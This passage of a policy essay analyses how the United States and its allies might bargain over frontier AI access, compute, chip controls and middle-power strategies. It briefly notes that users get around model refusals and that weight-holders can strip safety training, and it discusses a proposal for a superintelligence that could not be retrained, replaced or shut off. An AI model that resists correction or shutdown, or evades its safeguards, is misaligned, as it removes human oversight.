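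This proposal is the closest to a hierarchical alliance. Belfield also considers whether allies excluded from such a project could build a rival one. Dutch chip machinery, Asian factories and Canadian and British researchers give them some leverage. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for defence against China. Washington could threaten to withdraw that defence, and Belfield doubts that the three could protect themselves without it or that Britain or France would protect them. Military protection could therefore limit a client's choices about AI even if no agreement linked the two.

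### Access or protection in return for restraint

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on AI governance, suggests that the United States could give allies monitored access to private frontier models in exchange for domestic steps to stop the spread of AI weapons. The United States could also offer security assurances, including, in extreme cases, a place under its nuclear umbrella. For example, it could offer Taiwan more protection and money in return for a secure supply of chips and tighter export controls against rivals.

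The post sets out ways to give access to AI without losing the lead. Washington could share a model one to three generations old, or one built for a narrow purpose such as medicine. It could filter the answers, slow the model down, or cut off access. It could also supply computing power that clients may use to run models but not to train them.

Such benefits might be enough to win fairly small concessions. To persuade a state to give up its own advanced AI programme, the United States might have to offer what the post calls *power-sharing*, meaning technology or decision rights that change the balance of power between them. A government that gave up its programme for access that Washington could revoke would be weaker, but a share in decisions about the leading models would give it some control over the technology it would then depend on.

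A state that refused would mainly go without the benefits. The post suggests penalties agreed in advance for a state that signed and then cheated, such as sanctions or the loss of assets held by a third party. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is much harsher. It would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Pressure on a country would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting its AI development.

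CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States supply other countries with useful AI applications, so that they have less reason to want frontier computing power of their own. This is meant to partly limit their AI development without asking them to promise limits.

### How the proposals compare with the nuclear bargain

| Bargain | Can others see the forbidden activity? | Can the protector withdraw the benefit? | Could the client have built the technology anyway? |
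| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear restraint | Mostly, with inspectors and spies | Fuel and loans, easily; troops, at a cost | Several clients could |
| Chips for Peace | Large data centres, yes; what they compute, not reliably | Hosted models, yes; chips and weights already delivered, no | Very few members |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Movements of chips, yes; their use, only with new hardware | New chips, yes; old ones only with remote enforcement | Very few importers |
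| Allied project | Yes, inside the project; less so outside it | Hosted access, yes; local copies, with difficulty | Perhaps a group of allies together |
| Restraint for access or protection | Depends on what the client promises | Access, within hours; protection, more slowly | China could; most allies could not |

AI training is easier to detect than uranium enrichment in one way, because frontier data centres are so large. Belfield estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. But the use of chips is harder to verify, because the same chips can train models and run them, whereas inspectors can measure whether uranium is fit for a reactor or a bomb. One option Belfield lists is to limit how fast exported chips can communicate with one another. A buyer could still run models on them but would struggle to link thousands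 of them for training.

Smaller training runs are much harder to detect. Governments have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for extra scrutiny. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about 290 days. By Belfield's estimate, they would draw about 10 megawatts, one five-hundredth of the power of the giant site.

A protector can withdraw AI more easily than it could nuclear technology, as long as it shares access to the AI and not copies of it. The last column of the table matters more than ease of withdrawal, because a client can only offer to limit its AI development if it has some to limit.

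### Who could reach the frontier

*Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses mainly customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. By computing power, 72 percent went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share has been growing, and a Taiwanese report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* by 何 (2026), puts it at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. It adds that China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

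Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI put China at 15 percent of the world's large AI clusters in May 2025, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes China will have about 15 percent of all AI computing power in 2031.

| Estimate | United States | China | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Large AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
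| Forecast for 2031 | about 69% | about 15% | about 16%, including Europe's 5% |

The Chinese figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster data for China as a lower bound because they cover only systems researchers have verified. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

A country may also host chips it cannot control, or rent chips located elsewhere. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and some of their data centres are abroad.

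American allies have very little AI computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than a single site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

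Cost is another obstacle for countries that want to develop frontier AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster for it $20.6 billion. It concludes that no middle power could stay at the frontier alone without something like a wartime economy. A country that catches up in AI has to keep spending to avoid falling behind again, whereas a nuclear weapon still works decades after it is built.

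Abecassis and colleagues think a group of middle powers could do it. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips were no faster than H100s, the five together could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. Belfield expected training a leading model in around 2028 to take between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ operations. So Europe could perhaps train one model near the bottom of that range, though it would also need chips for experiments and for serving users. Other countries are still far behind the United States and China, which account for nearly all the estimated training computation for frontier models in Epoch AI's database, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

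The group would still depend on chips from American companies. South Korea and Taiwan had other suppliers of nuclear technology to approach, but Washington could now block most attempts to reach the AI frontier by refusing export licences, even if the client had not promised to limit its AI development.

### What a promise not to try is worth

Suppose that reaching the frontier would be worth 50 units to a country and that trying would cost 10. A country with a 5 percent chance of success expects to gain 2.5 units, so it will not try. It gives up nothing by promising not to try, and the protector should pay nothing for the promise. Six countries that pool their resources might have a 40 percent chance. They expect to gain 20 units for the same 10, so they would lose 10 by not trying. If the protector would lose 30 units to a new rival, it expects to lose 12 if they try and would pay up to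 that amount to stop them.

The most important promise may therefore be not to pool resources. Washington could try to obtain it by offering each country a slightly better deal than the group could. Cha's argument about American alliances in Asia would also apply, because clients find it harder to combine against a protector when each deals with it separately.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO countries and China have agreed to limits, and considers states outside the agreement that have much less but "non-negligible" capability. Even a small chance of harm from these states can matter if the harm would be large enough. A state several years behind hardly affects the leading countries while they race ahead, but it can catch up if they stop. Restraint from weaker states therefore becomes more valuable once the strongest states have accepted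 limits.

### Which controls would be worth having

For now, a protector would gain more from concessions other than a promise not to build superintelligence. A client can help control chip exports, for example, even if it could never build a frontier model. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Honest accounting differences could explain part of the gap, but tighter Malaysian customs checks would probably help Washington more than Malaysia's promise not to build superintelligence.

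Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host data centres will shape who controls AI. Developers want sites they can open quickly, and the UAE competes with the United States on speed. CNAS recommends safeguards to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. Both countries have the money and energy to expand, so a limit on total capacity would require them to give up data centres they could otherwise build.

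Clients need Washington's goodwill to profit from hosting data centres. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled trade in computing power across 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, since everyone pays similar prices for chips. Weak regulation or poor political relations with buyers can cancel out the advantage of cheap electricity. As with the Pacific bases, hosting could also make a client a target, in this case because of a model it does not control. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

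A few client states have much more to bargain with because they could help a rival make its own chips. If the Netherlands or Japan supplied Chinese chipmakers freely, American export controls would lose much of their force. A promise to refuse is therefore valuable to Washington, which also cannot easily replace either country as a supplier.

A protector could use control over its clients' AI regulation either to tighten it or to loosen it. O'Keefe and Belfield want partners to adopt strict common rules so that no country becomes a haven for unsafe development. The June 2026 statement on AI opportunity commits its signatories to light regulation. If a client gives the protector a say over its AI law for one of these purposes, a later administration may use that power for the other.

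The training of models just below the frontier may become the most important item. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a country with a thirtieth of the computing power the leader used for its present model could match that model in a little over three years. The leader would be further ahead by then, but an ability dangerous enough to forbid would still be dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists the weakening of training thresholds among the developments that could make restraint unworkable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests slowing this process by securing algorithms and data as well as chips.

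Growth in the number of chips causes the same problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused frontier development while their computing power keeps growing. Each month, a secret attempt would take less time to reach the frozen frontier, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, the agreement can hold for about 19 months. The figure depends on the assumptions, but it suggests that fixed limits would need regular revision.

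### Fewer races or a new one

Supporters of these bargains think they would make AI development less of a race. O'Keefe argues that countries may loosen their rules to attract companies, and that common standards would prevent this. Belfield expects a joint project to have a clear enough lead to take its time over safety. It would also alarm rivals less than a purely American project, because Washington could hardly secretly persuade a dozen governments to join a surprise attack.

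In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a US-led race for superintelligence would be self-defeating. If superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive military advantage, China or Russia would have reason to attack the project before it finished. A larger American lead would make this worse, because a rival with no hope of winning the race has more reason to stop it. Allied membership might calm fears of a surprise attack, but a rival could still fear what the alliance would do once it had won.

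Katzke and Futerman favour verified restraint that includes China. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, mutual racing 1, and holding back while the other races 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to hold back, so inspections that raised this chance from 40 to 70 percent would change the decision. If racing alone were worth 5, each side would race however much it trusted the other. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how much a state would gain by winning.

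They also disagree about concentrated power. Belfield accepts that an allied project might reduce perhaps four frontier projects to one, but argues that rising costs are already concentrating the field and that Congress and the courts could supervise a public project. Katzke and Futerman doubt that democratic checks would survive if a government controlled a superintelligence. Abecassis and colleagues are concerned about the danger to the clients, whose supplier could take their data, worsen their terms of trade or build its own values into their systems.

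Resentment is likely even among close allies. Nury Turkel, writing for the Hudson Institute about the 2025 chip rule, argued that export controls should constrain adversaries, not allies. Belfield expects the Secure Chips Agreement to attract the same criticism as the NPT, that it unfairly divides countries into those that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. He replies that chip controls already exist, and that under an agreement countries would at least know how to qualify for access.

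Excluding rivals also encourages them to make their own chips. O'Keefe concedes that Chips for Peace would be much weaker if China developed an independent chip industry and stayed out. China's output is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

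## Whether the promise would hold, and what clients can do

When a client gives up developing AI, restarting gets harder every year because its researchers move abroad, its chips age and the leading developers get further ahead. The protector can then ask for more in return for the same protection and access.

### The second year of a bargain

In the earlier numerical example, the client had 3 units of security and 9 of autonomy on its own, and would concede at most 4 units of autonomy to raise its security to 7. Now suppose there is a second year, and a client that stops building in the first would have only 1 unit of security alone in the second. Its welfare outside the alliance would fall from 12 to 10, so the protector could extract up to 6 units of autonomy instead of 4.

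| What happens | First year | Second year | Client's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The client stays outside and keeps building | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| It concedes 3 units in both years | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| It concedes 3 units, and the protector then demands 6 | 13 | 10 | 23 |
| It stays outside but falls behind anyway | 12 | 10 | 22 |

Both sides would gain from a lasting deal at 3 units. But a client that expects the protector to use its full bargaining power in the second year would get 23 by signing and 24 by staying outside, so it refuses. It may refuse even if the protector intends to keep the original terms, because the client cannot be sure of that.

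The protector can solve this by compensating the client in advance. If it asks for only 1 unit in the first year, the client gets 15 units that year and 10 the next, which is more in total than it would get by staying outside. A longer bargain requires more compensation, because in each later year the client gets 2 units less than it would if it were independent. With ten later years instead of one, the protector would have to ask for nothing in the first year and give the client 16 units.

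The client can also keep part of its capability. Suppose it retains enough researchers and chips to have 2 units of security on its own in the second year. The protector can then demand at most 5 units, and a client that conceded 3 in the first year breaks even. West Germany and Japan got something similar in the nuclear bargain when they gave up weapons but kept the right to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel.

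The last row of the table is the relevant comparison for most countries. A client that would have fallen behind anyway gets 22 outside the alliance, so it does better by signing, even if the protector squeezes it later. Its main danger is depending on a supplier it cannot replace.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) covers an extreme version of this problem, in which the United States is about to obtain AI powerful enough to overwhelm any rival. The paper examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use the AI to destroy them, since they might attack first if it failed.

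They identify two obstacles. The *power-shift problem* is that a penalty for breaking the promise may look large today but trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The *type-shift problem* is that intentions change. Officials leave office, so an adversary that trusts the current president can't be sure of the next one, and officials who stay may want more once domination is within reach.

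States often prove their intentions by incurring a *sunk cost*, one they cannot recover whatever they do later. Mobilising an army, for example, shows that a government cares about a dispute. Sunk costs work badly as proof of restraint, because an aggressive state has even more reason to incur them than a peaceful one if a few more years of peace would let it reach a position from which it could dominate everyone.

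*Tying hands* means arranging a penalty that the state suffers only if it breaks its word, such as damage to its reputation. In Patell and Guest's model, this restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. If domination is worth 50 units to a government and the penalty for breaking a promise is 10, it will make the promise and later break it. A penalty of 50 would be hard to arrange, because American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an enemy, and a dominant country would care less what other governments thought of it.

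More ambitiously, the United States could try to remove the option of attack altogether. Developers write documents called *model specifications* that describe how a model should behave, and they could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. They would then train the model to refuse to help with an attack. This would be an easy and somewhat useful signal of good intentions, but far from a guarantee. Users often find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can undo the training with little effort. Adversaries would also need to know that there was no secret model without the rule, and that the approved model would not help to build one. Even a model that refused to design weapons could contribute to research that made them possible.

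Patell and Guest also consider putting American assets in *escrow*, where a third party would hold them and return them only if the United States kept its promise. Computer chips might suit this well because the United States could house many of them in a country it does not control and still use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if Washington attacked someone. But an aggressive United States might take them back by force, or grow so rich that losing them no longer mattered. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative, but they think several weaker measures together could be enough if adversaries are unsure whether domination is possible.

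### What changes when the other side is an ally

An ally has less reason to fear an attack than to fear that the protector will raise its demands or withdraw access. The protector is less tempted to break this promise, so tying the protector's hands is more likely to work. In the two-year example, the protector gains 3 units by demanding 6 instead of the agreed 3. It would keep its word if it would otherwise lose more than 3 units because its other clients trusted it less. The United States still needs allies for chip machinery, bases and support against China, and would lose some of that help if it treated one of them badly.

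In other ways, allies are worse off than adversaries. Washington has a strong reason to reassure a country that might start a war, but a much weaker one to reassure a country that depends on the United States. A model specification that protects sovereignty would not help allies much, because a company can raise its prices and a government can order a cut-off without involving the model.

The type-shift problem applies to allies almost unchanged. A client might give up an AI programme for decades, while an American president serves at most eight years. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political analyst Ian Bremmer asks whether governments should bet on Trump policies that may lack "staying power". Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could make restraint more believable by giving itself a larger role in decisions to strike first. A law requiring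 its consent before the government cut off an ally's AI would work the same way, though a later Congress could repeal it.

The escrow idea fits allies best, because companies already want to put American chips on allied soil.

### Price rises, rationing and cut-off

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, distinguishes three risks for countries that import AI. The supplier may raise its prices or sell them a weaker version. It may ration supply, as oil exporters do when they cut production. Or it may cut them off. Leicht wants governments to be clear about which risk they are addressing, because an expensive national system is a poor response to a price rise.

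The best protection against high prices is the ability to change suppliers. A government can design its software to work with different companies' models, which is cheap and can begin at once. Rationing is harder to guard against, since each answer a model gives uses computing power that the supplier could use for something else. Leicht recommends buying from data centres in several countries, with different owners.

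Leicht suggests preparing for a complete cut-off with secure national data centres for defence and other critical uses, and a developer in an allied country that everyone could fall back on. France's Mistral is the obvious candidate in Europe. It was worth $14 billion after a funding round led by ASML, according to Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026). Leicht accepts that these measures would only reduce the damage. A country that ran its whole economy on its own weaker models as a precaution would be poor by the time a cut-off happened.

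In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects rationing of new AI models to become normal. American security agencies would get each model first, followed by selected defenders of important networks and then companies that had passed security checks. Everyone else would wait for months. Falling costs would not solve this, because they make last year's best model cheap, while each new leading model has tended to cost more than the one before.

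### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht's main remedy is a contract he calls *compute for access*. The client offers an American company sites, electricity and fast permits for data centres. In return, the company promises to sell its models there whenever it sells them to American customers. In a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he suggested that a country offering a gigawatt within one to two years could probably get such a deal. The companies are short of computing power and would pay for most of the construction, although the client might have to subsidise the electricity.

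The client could enforce the contract by cutting off the power. Figures for a larger project in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) imply that a gigawatt of AI data centres costs roughly $50 billion, so a company would have a lot to lose. Before construction, the company can easily choose another country because production costs differ little between countries. The client's position improves once the data centres are built, because the company has already sunk its money into them, at least until the chips need replacing.

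The weakness is that this penalty falls on the company, while the US government may be the one that orders it to stop serving foreigners. A contract can hardly require an American company to break American law, and Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order within hours. Leicht expects companies with large investments abroad to lobby for exemptions. He also points out that the June order did not break the principle of equal access, because Americans lost access to Fable 5 too. The US government would struggle to argue that a model is too dangerous for Britain if any American business can buy it.

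This is a fair answer for ordinary commercial models. For restricted ones such as Mythos, Leicht thinks allies would have to meet American security standards, which would inevitably cover their ties to China. The client would then have to give up autonomy, as well as provide electricity, in exchange for access.

Experience so far is not very encouraging. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States ran into trouble after Washington brought food standards into the talks in December 2025. OpenAI then backed away from its part of the plan, citing copyright rules and energy prices. It also partly withdrew from a Norwegian project, which Microsoft took over. Leicht concludes that clients should make agreements with companies rather than the US government, but OpenAI's conduct suggests that companies are unreliable too. When he spoke in June, no existing data centre deal included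 the guarantee he wanted.

### Leverage from machines and minerals

Some clients supply things that American companies cannot easily replace. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and Japan makes chip equipment and materials. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht calls such bottlenecks the most promising basis for a middle power's policy. Chatham House advises governments to concentrate on one or two strengths, block foreign takeovers of the companies involved, and trade what those companies offer for long-term access to models. This approach is quick and fairly cheap because the companies already exist.

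guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, objects that ASML has brought the Netherlands almost no leverage in practice. During negotiations over export controls, it mainly attracted more American pressure. The United States could respond to a Dutch refusal through trade, finance or military protection, and it is much stronger in all of them. The essay proposes that middle powers pool their bottlenecks and bargain together.

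Suppose that keeping its best models from allies is worth 10 units to Washington, and that each of five allies can do it 4 units of harm by withholding goods. One ally cannot change Washington's decision, but three can, because together they do 12 units of harm. If all five join, they still succeed when Washington buys off two of them, but not when it buys off a third, because the remaining two can do only 8 units of harm. A coalition therefore needs more than the minimum number of members if it is to succeed after Washington buys some of them off.

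Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues against using these supplies as a weapon, because that would provoke the confrontation clients want to avoid. It recommends making both sides aware of how much they depend on each other instead. But even a peaceful joint effort could meet resistance, since Washington could, as the paper points out, apply the wording of its draft letter on exclusivity to a project among its own allies. If Washington did object, a coalition that had renounced pressure would have little to bargain with.

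Minerals can provide leverage too, as China has shown. In April and October 2025, it extended its export controls on rare earths, and it began to require licences for foreign products that contained even traces of Chinese material, according to the Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*. China could risk this because it dominates the supply and does not rely on American protection. A client such as Australia has valuable mines, but it does not dominate the supply and it relies on American protection.

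### The threat to turn to China

Tom Davidson proposes making the threat explicit in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* He posted the plan on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, in May 2026, and the research organisation Forethought published it in its newsletter. Davidson assumes that AI will soon speed up its own development and that American companies will probably build superintelligence first. He argues that middle powers should help the United States compete with China and demand equal access to frontier AI in return, including for their armed forces. If Washington refuses, he thinks they should be willing to sell their chips and chip machinery to China instead.

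Davidson's plan also includes milder measures. Middle powers could host data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies and use American AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive. He thinks access alone might keep them prosperous. Much of the profit from AI could go to the owners of the factories, brands and expertise it works with, most of which are outside the United States.

Clients can try to improve their outside option by threatening to switch sides, but the threat is least believable from the countries with the most to withhold. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would risk losing American protection. The Netherlands is safer from China but depends on American help against Russia. China would also have to offer something better, and it is short of chips. Davidson concedes that the idea is far outside what governments now discuss, but expects that to change as they see what AI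 can do. Leicht accepts that some countries may do well by playing the two powers off against each other, but thinks most should choose the United States.

Davidson has two proposals for when American power might make such threats useless. Allies could obtain the means to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. This resembles escrow, except that the chips would be in the United States, and an American government seems very unlikely to agree. Allies could also insist that superintelligence refuse to help anyone attack them. Davidson recognises that this would bind the United States only if Americans could no longer retrain the system, replace it or switch it off, which would mean handing political and military power to an AI permanently. For now, he suggests that allies ask to see the specifications of models that the US government uses, while they still have something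 to offer.

A client could instead support its protector and hope for the best. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the protector would have to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid an extremely destructive war with its rival. If each of these had a 70 percent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all three would be about 34 percent. The protector would then still have to treat its client well. If that also had a 70 percent chance, the overall chance would fall to about 24 percent.

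### Open-weight models as a fallback

Chinese open-weight models give clients a less drastic outside option, because a client can use them without changing sides. They also limit what an American supplier can demand. If the best American model is worth 10 units to a client and a free alternative is worth 8, the client will give up at most 2 units, in money or autonomy, for the American one. Clients can download the alternative today, but they need chips to run it.

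How useful this is depends on how far behind the open models are. Abecassis and colleagues put the gap at about three months for some abilities and more than six months overall. They expect it to grow because security agencies will press developers not to publish the weights of dangerous models. Leicht adds in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that Chinese companies seem to be retreating from open release. There is some recent evidence for this. The investor Tunguz reports in *The Great Segmentation* that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released a smaller model freely but introduced a review, tied to $10 billion in revenue, for companies hosting its best one. That condition would affect very few users, but it shows a developer can change its terms from one model to the next.

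Chinese models can also create a new dependence. Emily Weinstein, a former US Commerce Department official, said at an event covered by Axios that China often supplies the surrounding infrastructure at little or no cost. A country that accepts it may later find that American systems are incompatible with it. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own machines largely avoids this problem.

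Middle powers could also publish an open model. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that they pool money and talent to stay one or two steps behind the frontier, which would preserve competition and keep prices low. The proposal is based on the view that most of the profit will go to chipmakers and businesses that use AI, rather than to the companies that train models.

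Leicht thinks Washington would hate the idea. If a free copy appeared four months after each American model, American companies would have only that long to earn back their investment, and defenders would have only that long to prepare before criminals got the same abilities. He also doubts that followers can keep up, because they learn from the leading companies' models and those companies are restricting access.

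The two sides of this dispute disagree about how much a short lead matters. In cyber defence, a model that is six months old may be of little use against an attacker with the latest one. In manufacturing, a new product may take two years to reach customers, and Leicht himself grants that a few months would then hardly matter. The fallback is therefore quite good for most of the economy but poor for security, where a client has most reason to fear a cut-off.

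### Building a frontier model together

Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle powers need not choose between depending on foreign AI and growing weaker without it. They propose a joint project, modelled partly on Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN, in which these countries would share computing power, data and researchers. Of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this figure includes people who have already left for American companies. Even a failed attempt would leave the project's members with data centres, trained staff and a stronger bargaining position.

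Estimates of the cost differ widely. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a single training run and the computers for it would together cost less than $30 billion in 2028. Leicht's rough guess for a whole project is $500 billion over four years, including $275 billion to $300 billion for about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and their data centres. Abecassis and colleagues point to developers such as DeepSeek that came close to the frontier cheaply. Leicht replies that the famous low figures cover only the final training run and leave out the earlier experiments. His total could be far off, as he admits, but he is right that a laboratory needs much more than one run.

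Europe's actual plans are much smaller. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, according to Brookings. Governments would provide up to €10 billion and hope to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The total, about $35 billion, is roughly an eighth of what Leicht thinks the computing power for a frontier project would cost. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, and at that rate they would spend $35 billion in under three weeks.

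Brookings therefore recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea aim more narrowly, at AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and factories, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as how capable it is. Japan has started with Noetra, a project to build models for robots and industry with money from 44 companies and organisations. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, less than 1 percent of the number in Leicht's estimate. Even this strategy would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years if done properly, and the systems would still run on American chips.

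Leicht thinks Washington would hesitate less to refuse chips to Europe than to China, because Europe would not respond by building its own chip industry. Washington could also deny the project the American AI systems that now write much of the code in leading laboratories. US officials already dislike the idea of digital sovereignty. Axios reported that Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, has called it "backward and counterproductive".

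The coalition would need its control over bottlenecks in the chip supply chain to keep getting chips, but some of the countries that control them might not join. Leicht expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out at first because they value their own ties with Washington. The remaining members, the European Union, Canada and Australia, would have ASML but not Korean memory or Japanese equipment. To discourage later defections, he would have each member pay most of its share at the start, with no right to take it back.

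Leicht does not expect any of this to happen, and would turn to it only if trading compute for access failed. guywj would first try a bargaining coalition, which could later become the basis of a joint laboratory. Abecassis and colleagues want to begin at once, because a delayed start may come too late. The two-year example partly supports them, since a client's outside option also declines while it waits. In June 2026 Leicht estimated that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, bringing it to about $600 billion by December.
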